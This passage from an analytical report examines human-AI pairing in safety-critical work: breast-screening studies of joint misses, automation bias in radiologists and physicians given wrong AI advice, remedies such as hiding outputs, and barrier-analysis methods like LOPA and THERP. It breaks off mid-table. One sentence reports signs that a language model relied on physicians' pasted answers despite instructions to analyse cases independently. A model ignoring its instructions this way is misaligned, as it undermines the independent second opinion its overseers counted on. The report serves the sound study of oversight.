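- One radiologist measured all the cancers.
- The 14 radiologists often disagreed about what they saw.

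The German study found the opposite pattern for size. Among invasive cancers up to 10 mm, the model caught 36 of 39 and the average reader caught 28. The two studies used different models, so both results could be right. In that case, a unit would need to find out what its own model misses instead of relying on a general description of "AI".

The studies agree more about lobular cancer, which often leaves only subtle signs on a mammogram. In Germany, the model caught 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average reader caught 7. In Seoul, 8 of the 66 cancers that only the model found were lobular, compared with 1 of the 38 that only radiologists found, although the overall difference in cancer types could have been chance. The Seoul model did less well in women who had kept the treated breast after surgery. They accounted for 68% of the cases that only radiologists found and 41% of those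 that only the model found. Surgical scars on the images may have affected the model's performance.

The number of cancers missed does not show how dangerous they are. All nine invasive cancers that only the German model found had features that usually go with slow growth. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and radiologists caught all four. The model caught 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers overall and the average reader about 10, so the difference is only about two women. If a larger study found the same difference, replacing a reader with the model could increase the number of cancers found and still miss some of the most dangerous ones. Lehnen and colleagues note that MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI-supported screening, did not show this effect.

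### Testing the multiplication argument

These counts matter for Radpour's calculation that a model spotting 70% of laboratory hazards would cut a person's misses from 20% to 6%. The calculation multiplies the two miss rates, which assumes that the misses are independent. Without that assumption, the share of hazards that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Radpour also calculates that the model would cut the misses of a tired night-shift worker from 50% to 15%, but without independence the result could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

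Radpour expects the worker and the model to miss hazards independently because a language model does not get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to unsafe shortcuts. This is a good argument about lapses. If a worker overlooks an open flame at 3 a.m., a model has a fair chance of catching it, because the flame is not intrinsically hard to recognise. The argument is weaker for hazards that are obscure or that depend on facts neither the worker nor the model has. A build-up of static electricity, one of Radpour's examples, could be such a hazard if nobody has recorded the conditions that cause it.

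The breast cancer data suggest roughly how much the 6% could rise if misses are not independent. In Seoul, the number of joint misses was about 60% of the way from the number expected under independence to the highest possible number. In the Dutch study, it was about halfway. Applying those proportions to the range from 6% to 20% gives about 15% and 13%. This is only an illustration, because laboratory hazards differ from tumours and the cancer figures include some tumours that may have been invisible. It also assumes that the worker acts on every correct warning.

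A clinical study that Radpour cites in support also found a smaller improvement than the multiplication implies. Decision support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a 45% reduction, whereas going from 20% to 6% would be a 70% reduction.

Even if the pair missed 15% of hazards, it would miss a quarter fewer than the person alone. So Radpour is still right that a score of 70% does not by itself make a model useless or unsafe, though it doesn't make the pair safe either. Radpour calls for tests that measure joint detection and the correlation between errors. For the laboratory example, that would mean giving people and models the same hazards and counting how many both catch, only the person catches, only the model catches, and both miss.

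### The price of acting on either alarm

All these gains depend on somebody acting whenever either party raises an alarm, which also means acting on the false alarms of both. The share of healthy women with an alarm is

P(either raises a false alarm) = P(reader does) + P(model does) − P(both do).

It helps when the reader and the model raise the same false alarms, because two alarms about the same healthy woman lead to only one recall. A model that differs from the reader may catch cancers the reader misses, but it is also likely to flag healthy women the reader would not. In Seoul, the model raised false alarms for 28 of 454 women without cancer. Radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as normal, so nearly all of the model's false alarms would have been additional ones.

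The Stockholm trial shows the price at each stage:

| Who reads first | Cancers found | False alarms at first reading | Women without cancer recalled after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 3,854 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and the model | 261 | 4,711 | 1,295 |
| The model alone | 246 | 2,916 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and the model | 269 | 5,733 | 1,447 |

Adding the model to two radiologists found 19 more cancers but raised 1,879 more false alarms to discuss. The discussion removed most of these, so only 68 more women without cancer were recalled. The trade-off was worse in the German study, with 149 more recalls for 10 more cancers. The Dutch researchers simply counted an alarm from either the radiologist or the model as a recall. Compared with ordinary double reading, this raised recalls from 1,244 to 2,112 and found about 49 more cancers. The comparison puts the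 model at a disadvantage, because the figure for double reading came from decisions the two radiologists made together.

A unit can change the model's cut-off. Lowering it moves some cancers out of the joint-miss cell but adds false alarms. Dembrower and colleagues used a cut-off of 53.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Jung and colleagues used 10 on the same company's product. The four counts apply only to the cut-off used to produce them, so the unit has to repeat them if it chooses another.

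Discussing disagreements reduces false alarms, but it can also lose the extra detections. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres. The model could not read mammograms from a further 8.7% of the original group, for instance because of breast implants, and a unit would still need two people to read those. The study's sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that emerged within 39 months.

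| | Two human readers | One human reader and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught if either alarm counts | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Healthy women cleared if neither raises an alarm | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Cancers caught after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Because the model and the person missed different cancers, adding the model led to about 70 more cancers being flagged before arbitration, along with roughly 1,400 more false alarms. After arbitration, the gain was only about nine cancers, which could have been chance. The arbitrators had overruled the model on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

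The arbitrators often had good reason to dismiss the model's alarms. Researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the model had marked the wrong place. An alarm like that is right only by luck, so an analyst should count a cancer as found only if the mark is on it. But in 24 women the model had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still dismissed the alarm.

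The Stockholm radiologists also seem to have discounted the model. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of women whom only the model had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. When only one radiologist had flagged the case, they recalled 14.2%, of whom 3.4% had cancer. If they had treated both sources alike in the discussion, the cancer rates among recalled women would probably have been closer, though the signs the model picked up may have been harder for a person to see.

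A cancer that the model marks but two readers dismiss has the same result for the woman as one that both the model and the readers miss. It needs its own line in the barrier table because the remedy is different. The unit already has the information, so it has to change how people decide whether to act on it.

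## When the model's error causes the operator's error

A reader and a model can both miss a cancer because it is faint, or the model can leave it unmarked and the reader, seeing no mark, can pass the images as normal. This influence is possible whenever an operator sees a model's output, but most of the counts in the previous section leave it out because the readers and models worked separately.

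Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine when its output, or lack of output, is wrong. Researchers introduced the term in 1998, in a study of pilots in simulated flights. The bias can cause errors of commission, such as recalling a patient because of a false mark on a scan, and errors of omission, such as dismissing a visible cancer because the software didn't mark it.

### A formula for a reader who sees the output

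In the sequential model of Strigini and colleagues, the program processes the images first, and the reader then looks at the images and the marks together. The reader makes the final decision, so the pair misses a cancer whenever the reader does:

P(human fails) = P(fails | model right) × P(model right) + P(fails | model wrong) × P(model wrong).

The vertical bar means "given that". The difference between the two conditional probabilities is an index, *t*:

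*t* = P(fails | model wrong) − P(fails | model right).

If *t* is 0, the reader does equally well whether the model is right or wrong. If *t* is 1, the reader is right whenever the model is right and wrong whenever it is wrong. Putting *t* into the first formula gives a shorter one:

P(human fails) = P(fails | model right) + *t* × P(model wrong).

This explains why, in the researchers' invented example, improving the model on easy cancers prevented so few misses. The example uses these figures:

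| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Model misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the model is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the model is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| *t* | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The reader misses 0.14 + 0.04 × 0.07 = 0.143 of the easy cancers and 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.41 = 0.605 of the difficult ones. Weighting these by how common each kind is, the reader misses 0.189 of all cancers.

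Making the model ten times less likely to miss easy cancers prevents about 5.7 model misses per 100 cancers. Each prevented model miss lowers the reader's chance of a miss by only 0.04, so the reader misses about 0.2 fewer cancers. The same improvement on difficult cancers prevents only 3.7 model misses, but each one prevented lowers the reader's chance of a miss by 0.50, so the reader misses about 1.8 fewer.

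Even with a perfect model, the rate would be 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166, because the reader would still miss some cancers that the model had marked. Lowering the rate further would require the reader to change, for example by learning to take correct marks more seriously.

The calculation assumes that readers keep reacting to the model in the same way. A reader who notices the model has improved may check less carefully, which would raise *t*. Strigini and colleagues thought this unlikely when the improvement is small, because cancers are so rare in breast screening that a reader would hardly notice the difference.

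### Telling influence from shared difficulty

*t* can be large even when the model influenced nobody. In the Seoul count, the radiologists missed 79% of the cancers that the model missed and 24% of those it found, which gives a *t* of 0.55. The researchers ran the model after the radiologists had written their reports, so it could not have affected them.

Mixing easy and difficult cases inflates the index in the same way. Across all the cancers in the invented example, the reader misses 46% of those the model missed and 16% of those it marked, so the pooled *t* is 0.31. The average of the values for easy and difficult cancers, weighted by how common each kind is, is only 0.09. Most of the pooled figure arises because the model's misses are concentrated among cancers that are also hard for the reader.

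To separate the model's influence from the difficulty of the case, an analyst needs to know what the same person would have decided without the output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. Attributing all 93 to the model would overstate its influence, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without help. The other 12 answers had changed from right to wrong, while 477 answers in the whole trial changed from wrong to right.

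The 12 are still a large share of the readings in which the model could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Pathologists had been right without help in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they went from right to wrong in at least 31% of those. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since experts don't always give the same answer twice. Induced errors were rare in this trial mainly because the model was rarely wrong.

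### Early experiments with marked mammograms

The first evidence of automation bias in breast screening came from a program that marked suspicious areas on scanned X-ray films. In a British trial, 50 readers judged mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, both with and without the program. On average, the program made no significant difference.

The trial included few cancers that the program had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set with 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers judged the set with the program's marks. They did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same images without the marks. The table leaves out six cancers that were probably invisible.

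| | Caught without the program | Caught with the program |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 cancers | 73% | 61% |
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| 9 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 67% | 55% |
| 5 cancers on images without any marks | 54% | 33% |

The largest drop was for the unmarked cancers, as automation bias would predict, but there were only five of them. The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the program did somewhat worse even on correctly marked cancers, and they recalled fewer healthy women. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that the group with the program may have been less inclined to recall anyone.

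Better evidence comes from the original trial, because the same readers saw the same images with and without the program. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes an analysis of 5,839 of the trial's reports that looked at each suspicious area separately. Compared with when they worked without the program, readers were less likely to notice a cancer or consider it malignant when the program left it unmarked, and more likely to do both when the program marked it. These opposite effects help explain why the trial found no average difference.

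The program also affected strong and weak readers differently. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial by the difficulty of each cancer and each reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. With the program, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six strongest caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. A plausible reason is that the program mostly failed to mark the difficult cancers. Weaker readers tended to miss these anyway, but the strongest readers would have caught more of them without the program. The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data and the strongest group had only six readers.

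It was not foolish of readers to treat the program's silence as a good sign. One study found about two marks per case, so nearly all of them were false, and an image without marks was unusual enough to be informative. The handbook chapter suggests three ways in which the silence could have led to a miss:

- The reader stopped searching too early.
- The reader noticed something ambiguous and took the lack of a mark as reassurance.
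- The reader let a doubtful case pass at first, expecting the marks to settle it.

A reader can do the last of these without breaking any rule or changing a decision from "recall" to "no recall", so an instruction to ignore missing marks would not prevent it.

### Wrong advice from current systems

More recent experiments often plant the errors, so that difficult cases alone can't explain why people and the model fail together. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5%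 among very experienced ones. For rating errors, *t* is therefore about 0.60 and 0.37. Experience helped in this task, unlike in the British trial, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these ratings wrong.

Wrong model output can lead operators both to miss necessary actions and to take unnecessary ones. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of patients hospitalized with severe breathing problems. The clinicians' treatment decisions were correct 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when a model gave the wrong diagnosis. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 41% and unnecessary ones from 40% to 55%.

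Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups, which received ChatGPT's advice on six cases. One group's advice was sound, and the other's had planted errors in three cases. The group with sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

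Some systems cite sources so that physicians can check an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one such system on 46 physicians, who answered questions about skin diseases before and after seeing its answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

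When physicians were right and the model was wrong, those who thought a cited source supported the model's answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they did so in 2 of 25. The study did not randomise the sources, though, and physicians who found an answer convincing may also have been more inclined to see support for it. Relying on apparent support was reasonable on the whole, but it was least useful for catching the most convincing errors. The model was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 66% of the others.

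Newer models make fewer mistakes, which lowers P(model wrong). Planted errors show what may happen when a mistake does occur. People have little reason to expect a mistake from a model that is nearly always right.

Evidence from routine care is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. This suggests the doctors were not simply copying its assessments, but it does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

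### Which errors second readers correct

People do not follow AI blindly, and they sometimes dismiss it too readily. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women. Either an AI model or another radiologist had already read each mammogram. The four could see the first reader's marks and accept, remove or add to them. The researchers randomized whether the AI or a radiologist read first, and whether the second reader was told which.

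How often the second readers corrected the AI's false alarms depended on what it had marked:

| What the AI had wrongly marked | False alarms corrected |
|---|---|
| Large calcium deposits | 63% (29 of 46) |
| Tiny calcium deposits | 46% (81 of 177) |
| Masses | 21% (9 of 42) |

A barrier table should therefore rate the second reader separately for each kind of false alarm.

Second readers were more likely to correct the first reader's error if the first reader was the AI. They also corrected an error more often when they knew who or what had gone first, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign of healthy scepticism, but the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to recognise. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI initially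 raised more false alarms.

Missed cancers were harder to correct than false alarms, because the second reader had to search for them without a mark to examine. Counting AI and human first readers together, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, and none that a radiologist had marked. Scepticism of AI can therefore cause errors too, as it did in Stockholm, where radiologists seemed to discount cases that only the model had flagged.

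Cancer was far more common among the women in this experiment than in a screening population, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison. The differences between arrangements are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Most studies test whether people do better with AI than without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found favourable results in 86%, but the studies measured very different things, including whether staff liked the system. A harder test is whether the pair does better than either the person or the model alone. The same paper cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that pairs rarely pass this test. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another analysis, in which clinicians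 with a language model did better on average than those without one, though the effects varied widely and the analysis found a substantial risk of bias from weak methods and unpublished results.

Two American trials show how a gap can arise between a model's performance alone and physicians' performance with it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided physicians, so those who had the model evidently failed to use much of what it could offer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had the model compare its assessment with the physician's and point out where they disagreed. Physicians then scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the physician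 or the model went first, compared with 75% without AI. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the pairs' scores.

A person and a model working together may score worse than the model alone and still be safer, because an average score does not show which errors remain. A physician might lower the average by rejecting good suggestions and still catch the one dangerous mistake. An analyst has to measure whether that happens rather than assume it because a person has the last word. Even if the pair scores better than the person alone, the person may not be catching the model's errors, because the whole gain could come from following the model when it is right.

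### Loss of skill

An operator who relies on a model for years may also become worse at the task. Alberdi and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automatic control in industry leaves people to watch the process and step in during emergencies, but takes away the everyday practice that would prepare them to do so.

Loss of skill and automation bias need different tests. Someone with automation bias does worse when the model's output is wrong but recovers when the model is switched off, whereas someone who has lost skill does badly without the model too. In the sequential formula, lost skill could raise both conditional probabilities, so even a perfect model would leave more misses than before.

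Trials that last an hour or two cannot detect loss of skill, and Strong and colleagues found that studies usually relied on short-term measures. An analyst should treat it as a credible failure mode whose frequency is unknown. A screening unit could test for it by having its readers judge a set of old cases without the model, once before introducing the model and then every year.

People may instead learn from long use when to distrust a model. Among Jabbour's clinicians, wrong output lowered accuracy by 9 points for those who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 for those who had not. But screening offers few chances to learn. If the model misses a tenth of the 36 or so cancers in an English reader's minimum yearly caseload, the reader has only three or four errors to learn from, and will not know about any that they also miss. Meanwhile, they see thousands of healthy women whose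 images the model leaves unmarked, and so learn to treat an unmarked image as safe.

### How well the remedies work

A screen can hide the model's marks until the reader has recorded an opinion. This ensures that somebody has looked at the images without help, but the reader can still change a correct answer after seeing the marks. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, and in 17 of 48 cases they still switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one. The readers in the British trial were also told to look at the films before the marks.

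Everett and colleagues compared physicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion with those who saw it first, and found no significant difference in overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The trial did not plant any errors, so it was a poor test of whether answering first protects against wrong advice. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the researchers saw signs that the model relied on those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A unit that wants two separate opinions therefore has to keep the person's answer from the model, as well as the model's answer from the person, until both have answered.

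The most dependable benefit of committing to an answer before seeing the model's may be the record it leaves. A unit that keeps both the first and the final answer can count how many errors the model corrected and how many it caused.

**Showing uncertainty**

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which had planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, along with a traffic light and a score for each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher on average than the other, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light was based on the average of three language models from different families, not on ChatGPT's own confidence, so part of the benefit may have come from a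 second opinion. A display based on the model's own confidence might help less, especially when the model is confident but wrong.

Explanations have a more mixed record. Of the 53 studies of explanations or displayed uncertainty in Strong's review, 38 reported benefits, but 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which pictures showing the basis for a model's output did not remove the harm from biased advice.

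**Training with known errors.** General training is not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores. All of them had the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. Practice on specific errors seems more promising. Sossavi's second readers were given a page on the AI's common failures and ten practice cases, and they corrected many of its false alarms. However, the study had no untrained group for comparison. The British readers had also seen examples of wrong marks beforehand.

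The handbook chapter suggests going further by occasionally planting cases with wrong model output in readers' normal work, much as flight simulators expose pilots to more mechanical failures than they would meet in the air. This would give readers some of the experience that ordinary screening doesn't. It would also take up their time, and the unit would have to make sure nobody mistook an invented case for a real patient's.

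**Hiding the output.** One version hides the output only when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this under favorable conditions, using the known diagnoses to hide every wrong output and a few correct ones. Clinicians instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Hiding the outputs raised accuracy only from 50% to 55%, still below the 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatments fell back to 41%, but missed treatments stayed at 42%. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it. The extra misses occurred mainly among clinicians who had never used such tools. Simulations of this remedy usually assume that people who see such a message will decide as they would without AI, but this experiment shows that they may not.

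The other version never shows one reader the model's output. That reader can't follow a wrong mark or be reassured by a missing one, so any remaining dependence between the reader's errors and the model's comes from cases that are hard for both, or from lost skill. The first two readers in the GEMINI study worked this way. Of these remedies, only this one removes the model's influence by design, provided the output doesn't leak through paperwork or conversation. It requires a full human reading of every case, which is the work that many screening programmes hope to save by introducing AI. When the reader and the model disagree, whoever settles the case will usually see the model's marks.

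## What counts as a barrier and how to assign one to each failure

Many barrier tables contain an entry such as "clinician reviews the output". Experiments on automation bias show that such a review may offer little protection, so an analyst needs rules for deciding which entries count as barriers. The most developed rules come from the oil, gas and chemical industries, where inspectors must decide how much credit to give a company for having a person respond to an alarm.

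### Detecting, deciding and acting

Some barriers are passive. A wall around a fuel tank holds a spill even if nobody notices it. An active barrier has to detect the failure, decide what to do, and act before the harm occurs. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, a talk by an engineer at the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shortens this to "detect – think – do". The barrier fails if any of the three fails:

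P(works) = P(detects) × P(decides correctly, having detected) × P(acts in time, having decided).

If each of these probabilities is 90%, the barrier works only 73% of the time. Chambers notes that companies often claim credit for a barrier after considering only whether it can detect the hazard.

Earlier cases show the parts failing separately. Most of the late crews at Halden never detected the faulty gauges. In the British study of past mammograms, detection worked but the decision failed in 24 women, where the model marked only the cancer and arbitrators dismissed its alarm.

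A team can measure whether a barrier will act in time. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after a tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005, gives an example. Fuel in a large tank rises by 2.43 metres an hour. After timing its staff in emergency exercises, the company allows ten minutes to stop the flow, during which the level rises by 0.4 metres, so the last alarm must sound at least 0.4 metres below the point of overflow. A hospital could time its nurses' responses to an alarm in the same way, and should include nurses who have never dealt with that alarm, since they will need the longest.

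### Three tests for a barrier

The fuel storage report accepts a barrier only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective barrier can prevent the harm without help from any other barrier. A high-level alarm on a tank can't do this alone, so it counts as a barrier only together with someone who knows what the alarm means and a valve or pump switch that person can reach.

An independent barrier shares no part, including people, with the failure it guards against or with any other barrier in the table. If a worker's mistake causes the failure, the simplest rule is to assume that the same worker will not respond correctly to the alarm. This rule is deliberately harsh, because people do catch their own mistakes. The report allows some credit for that if a specialist can show what would alert the worker and that the worker would have enough time to respond.

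Chambers lists three situations in which HSE refuses to count an operator as a separate barrier:

- The operator would have to use a valve or switch that belongs to another barrier.
- The operator relies on the sensor and display of the ordinary control system.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

The third requirement would disqualify much of what is called human oversight of AI. A nurse with four patients and a doctor who checks a drafted note between consultations both have other demands on their time.

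An auditable barrier leaves evidence that it still works. Engineers can test a sensor on a schedule. When the barrier is a person, the fuel storage report calls for observed exercises and performance records as well as training certificates. Chambers concedes that it is hard to establish whether operators stay as reliable as the original estimate assumed.

### From removing the hazard to training people

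Barriers are usually stronger when they require less of people at the moment of danger. The table lists five kinds, strongest first, with examples for the hypothetical pump that adjusts a patient's drug dose by itself.

| Kind of barrier | Example | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the hazard | The pump holds too little of the drug to kill anyone | Someone fits a larger container |
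| Interlock, which makes the unsafe action impossible | The pump has a maximum rate that the model cannot change | Someone sets the maximum too high |
| Independent check | A second nurse measures the patient's blood pressure and works out the dose | The second nurse trusts the first nurse's figures |
| Warning | An alarm sounds when the dose rises quickly | The nurse is elsewhere, or has learned to ignore the alarm |
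| Procedures and training | Nurses learn to check the dose every hour | A busy nurse forgets |

The fuel storage report follows much the same order but never presents it as a ranking. It prefers automatic shut-offs, limits the credit for an alarm, and gives written procedures no credit of their own because "they cannot identify a hazard or perform an action". A procedure counts only through the barrier it supports, for example by making an hourly check more reliable.

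The order is a starting point. An interlock can do harm if it stops a doctor from giving a dying patient more of a drug, and an untested interlock may be worth less than a tested check.

Designers can sometimes remove a model's failure at its source. If the warning light that flickers around 50% turns green at 52% and returns to red only below 48%, it doesn't need an alert operator. Engineers call this kind of fix hysteresis. Larwood and colleagues recommend it because a well-designed system damps a failure before it spreads.

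For AI agents, the ranking puts written instructions at the bottom, alongside training, and controls that block an action near the top. Pan and colleagues advise describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. They also suggest making the response stronger as the danger increases, from extra logging, to pausing and asking a human to confirm, to blocking the action or isolating the system.

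### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, puts numbers on a row of barriers. Several companies had developed versions of it by 1997, and according to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the first book on the method followed in 2001. The analyst starts with how often a failure occurs and multiplies by the chance that each barrier fails:

frequency of harm = frequency of failure × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …

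Suppose a worker does a task once a week and makes a particular mistake once in 100 attempts. The fuel storage report calculates the frequency as 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 mistakes a year. Suppose the mistake is sending fuel to a nearly full tank, and there are two barriers. In the first, an alarm alerts a different operator, who stops the flow. This barrier gets the usual failure probability of 0.1. The second is an automatic shut-off that has its own sensor and valve and an assumed failure probability of 0.01.

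| Barriers that count | Overflows per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 2 years |
| Alarm and operator | 0.052 | 19 years |
| Automatic shut-off | 0.0052 | 190 years |
| Both | 0.00052 | 1,900 years |

The analyst compares the result with a target. If the company tolerates one such overflow in 10,000 years, overflows are still about five times too frequent with both barriers in place. If the worker who chose the wrong tank also answers the alarm, the alarm doesn't count as a barrier, and the estimate returns to one overflow every 190 years.

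The 0.1 covers the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a guide for inspectors, lets an ordinary alarm reduce risk by a factor of ten at most. A company that wants to claim a larger reduction has to meet the stricter standard for safety systems. The 0.1 is therefore a limit set by convention, not a measured error rate. Under the fuel storage report, analysts should assume a worse figure if the operator would be under extra time pressure.

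A failure probability of 0.1 is far too generous for a person who checks an AI model's output. That figure assumes an alarm alerts the operator when something is wrong, but a cancer without a mark raises no alarm. In the double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers failed to find 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, a failure probability of 0.62. In the simulations with drafted replies to patients, 75% of the physicians missed the error. Using 0.1 for checks like these would make the estimated harm six or seven times too low.

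LOPA has often gone wrong. When HSE reviewed early analyses of fuel tanks after Buncefield, it found problems with equipment data, risk targets, the estimated chance of an explosion, and how the analyses accounted for people. Companies had underestimated the probability of human error, credited the same operator twice, and did not allow for common-cause equipment failures. Chambers adds that estimating human reliability can distract engineers from looking for barriers against the errors they have identified.

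### A comparison with a Bayesian network

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, set out to measure the risk when people and AI run a plant together. The study compared LOPA with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on other events. The case was a vessel that separates gas from liquid and can explode if the pressure gets too high. The LOPA assumed that a disturbance was certain to occur and gave four barriers these chances of failing:

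| Barrier | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Control system | 0.01 |
| Operator responding to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Automatic safety system | 0.01 |
| Operator shutting the plant down by hand | 0.01 |

Multiplying them gives an accident probability of 0.0000001, or one in ten million. The Bayesian network gave about 0.0000076 with favourable inputs and 0.00011 with unfavourable ones, which is 76 to 1,100 times the product.

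It would be tempting to read the gap as the price of ignoring dependence between people and AI. But the inputs changed along with the method. In the network, a sensor fails with a probability of at least 0.105, whereas the LOPA gives the entire control system 0.01. The inputs also have problems of their own:

- "AI" in the study's calculations means ordinary control systems, alarms and automatic shutdowns. Wen leaves out controllers that learn from data.
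- The LOPA counts human action twice, once for the alarm and once for the manual shutdown, as if the two were independent.
- The 0.01 for manual shutdown is Wen's figure for a trained person under no stress. This person would be acting in an emergency after every other barrier had failed.
- The control system gets a credit of 0.01, although the limit that Chambers describes for such systems is about 0.1.
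- In the network's one published table of combined causes, noise alone leads to human error 2.1% of the time and heat alone 10%, but together they make an error certain.
- The last barrier comes into play in 0.29% of cases with the favourable inputs and 0.13% with the unfavourable ones, although none of the failure probabilities is lower in the unfavourable set.

Applying the ordinary LOPA rules removes most of the difference. With 0.1 for the control system and no credit for the second human action, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, almost the same as the network's unfavourable figure. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the low estimate came from generous credits at least as much as from the method.

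Wen also concludes that people compensate greatly for AI failures, because an earlier analysis of the same vessel without any people gave a higher accident probability, 0.000815. That figure is based on a table that mistakenly lists each component's chance of lasting a year without a failure as its chance of failing. The pressure sensor, for example, fails at a rate of 500 per million hours, or 4.38 expected failures in a year of 8,760 hours. Its chance of lasting the year without a failure is e<sup>−4.38</sup>, or 1.25%, which the table gives as its chance of failing. As a result, the valve with the highest failure rate appears to be the most reliable part.

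The study is right that analysts seldom examine human and machine failures together, and a Bayesian network is a suitable tool for this. However, the study's numbers can't be used to judge how safe a human-machine pair is.

### How much a second check adds

In LOPA, a barrier either counts as independent or doesn't count. THERP, the nuclear industry's method for estimating human error, has formulas for partial dependence. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the method in draft form, and the final version followed in 1983. Let *N* be the second check's basic error rate, meaning how often it would fail if it were independent of the first. The table shows how often the second check fails when the first has failed, and how often both fail if each has a basic error rate of 0.1.

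| Dependence | Second check fails, given that the first failed | At *N* = 0.1 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
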